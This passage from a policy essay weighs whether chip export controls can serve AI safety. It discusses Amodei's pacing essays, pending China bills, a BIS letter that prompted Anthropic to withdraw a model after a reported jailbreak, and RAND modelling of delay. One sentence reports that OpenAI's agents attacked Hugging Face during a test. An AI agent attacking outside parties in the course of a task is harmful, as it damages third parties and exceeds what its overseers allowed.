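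In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". It also outlined a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, identifies the China policies Amodei asks for as the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The following month, congressional leaders were ready to pass those three bills, while the law that would slow American companies was still an outline.

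If Congress passes only the chip bills, the American lead will grow with no obligation to use it for safety. This would be Sullivan's 2022 policy with a new justification. President Trump has shown no interest in the other half of the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Relying on export controls may also make the third step harder. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American hegemony. Chinese officials would probably have objected to any American plan, but this one made it easy. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, makes a milder version of the point in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*.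 He accepts that the case for export controls may be sound but thinks that leading with them gives up political room to negotiate.

The New Indian Express makes a similar argument, based on a mathematical model that researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute built of a two-country race. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, this ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. A model with four parameters can't settle the question, and fewer chips would presumably slow the sprint. But the model suggests that sharing evidence of danger with Chinese developers could end a sprint that a chip ban would only slow.

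### An export letter for a model

The US government has also used an export power directly for what looks like a safety purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, BIS had sent the company a private "is informed" letter restricting access by foreigners, apparently because someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says on the programme that such a rule can cover foreign nationals inside the United States as well as customers abroad. He adds that the administration was not enforcing the model controls it had inherited from President Biden.

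The letter worked quickly, which people who worry about dangerous models may welcome, but it was poorly suited to the danger because an American could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner could. Anthropic presumably withdrew the model from everyone because it could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones. BIS published no reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger was real, whether a competitor's complaint had played a part or what would have satisfied the agency. BIS used the same kind of letter for ethane, and safety advocates who come to depend on such letters will have no way to insist that officials send them only for safety reasons.

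### The cost of having no chokepoint

These are reasons for distrust, but having no controls on chips is also dangerous. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND models what happens as AI capabilities become cheaper to copy. In the model, people seek a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs, so more people seek it as the cost falls, and governments may eventually be unable to police them all. Export controls raise the cost for people who would otherwise find the capability only just worthwhile. This gives governments limited time, which they can extend by choosing enforcement methods whose cost rises little as the number of suspects grows.

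A simple calculation shows how much bargaining could matter. If the cost of copying a capability falls by half at regular intervals, a control that multiplies the cost delays a developer by:

delay = halving time × log₂(cost multiplier)

Suppose costs halve every year. A control that triples them for an unauthorised developer delays it by about 19 months. If officials weaken the control in trade deals until it only doubles costs, the delay falls by seven months, to 12. Scrapping the control because officials might bargain with it would lose all 19 months. On these numbers, even a badly run control is worth keeping for its safety value unless its other harms outweigh the benefit of a year's delay.

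Some of that harm is hard to measure in months. The controls have given Chinese companies a reason to build a supply chain that no outsider can govern, and have helped to provoke restrictions on minerals that other countries need. They also do nothing about dangerous models at American companies. Restricting exports to China would not have prevented the incident that most alarmed Amodei, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test conducted by an American developer.

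Sytsma recommends using the time that chip controls provide to protect the particular inputs that turn a capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread. For a biological weapon, they could include laboratory materials. Controls on such inputs would also be chokepoints, but a government that could refuse only certain strands of DNA would have much less to offer in a trade negotiation than one that could refuse the chips behind a whole industry. Buterin also sees chip controls as a stopgap while people build better defences against computer attacks, epidemics and manipulation, because he expects a laptop to do within about five years what takes a supercomputer today.

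### Which version of the argument survives

An imperfect control can still provide months of extra time, and the chokepoint already exists, so the conclusion that nobody should build one for safety is too strong. TSMC and ASML hold their positions whether or not anyone governs them for safety, and the US government already uses its power over them. If safety advocates refused to engage with chip controls, the leverage would stay with the officials who have been bargaining with it.

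The weaker conclusion, that no single state should hold the chokepoint, is partly right. Needing other governments' agreement would have made it harder to trade the affiliates rule for magnets within weeks. But the members of CoCom went along with most of the "China tilt", and the nuclear suppliers exempted India. Consensus is also slow: CSIS finds that the Wassenaar Arrangement takes an average of three years to add or revise a control, longer than the delay in the example above. CSIS recommends smaller coalitions of like-minded governments, which would be faster but would leave out China, whose developers any safety agreement would eventually have to cover.

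The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that AI safety should not depend for years on a control whose holder can make exceptions for one buyer at a time without giving reasons that others can examine. Chip licences and "is informed" letters are both controls of this kind. A worldwide pause that applied to every machine would not be, nor would an inspectorate that counted chips but did not sell them. A regulator that deals with individual developers cannot avoid exceptions altogether, but a statute could require it to publish them, with reasons, before the chips ship.

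Such limits are also easier for Congress to set early. While it is still writing the Chip Security Act, Congress could add a sentence that restricts the use of Commerce's record of exported chips to catching smugglers. Once an administration has used the record in a trade negotiation, the officials who find it useful will have a reason to oppose such a limit, and the president could veto it.
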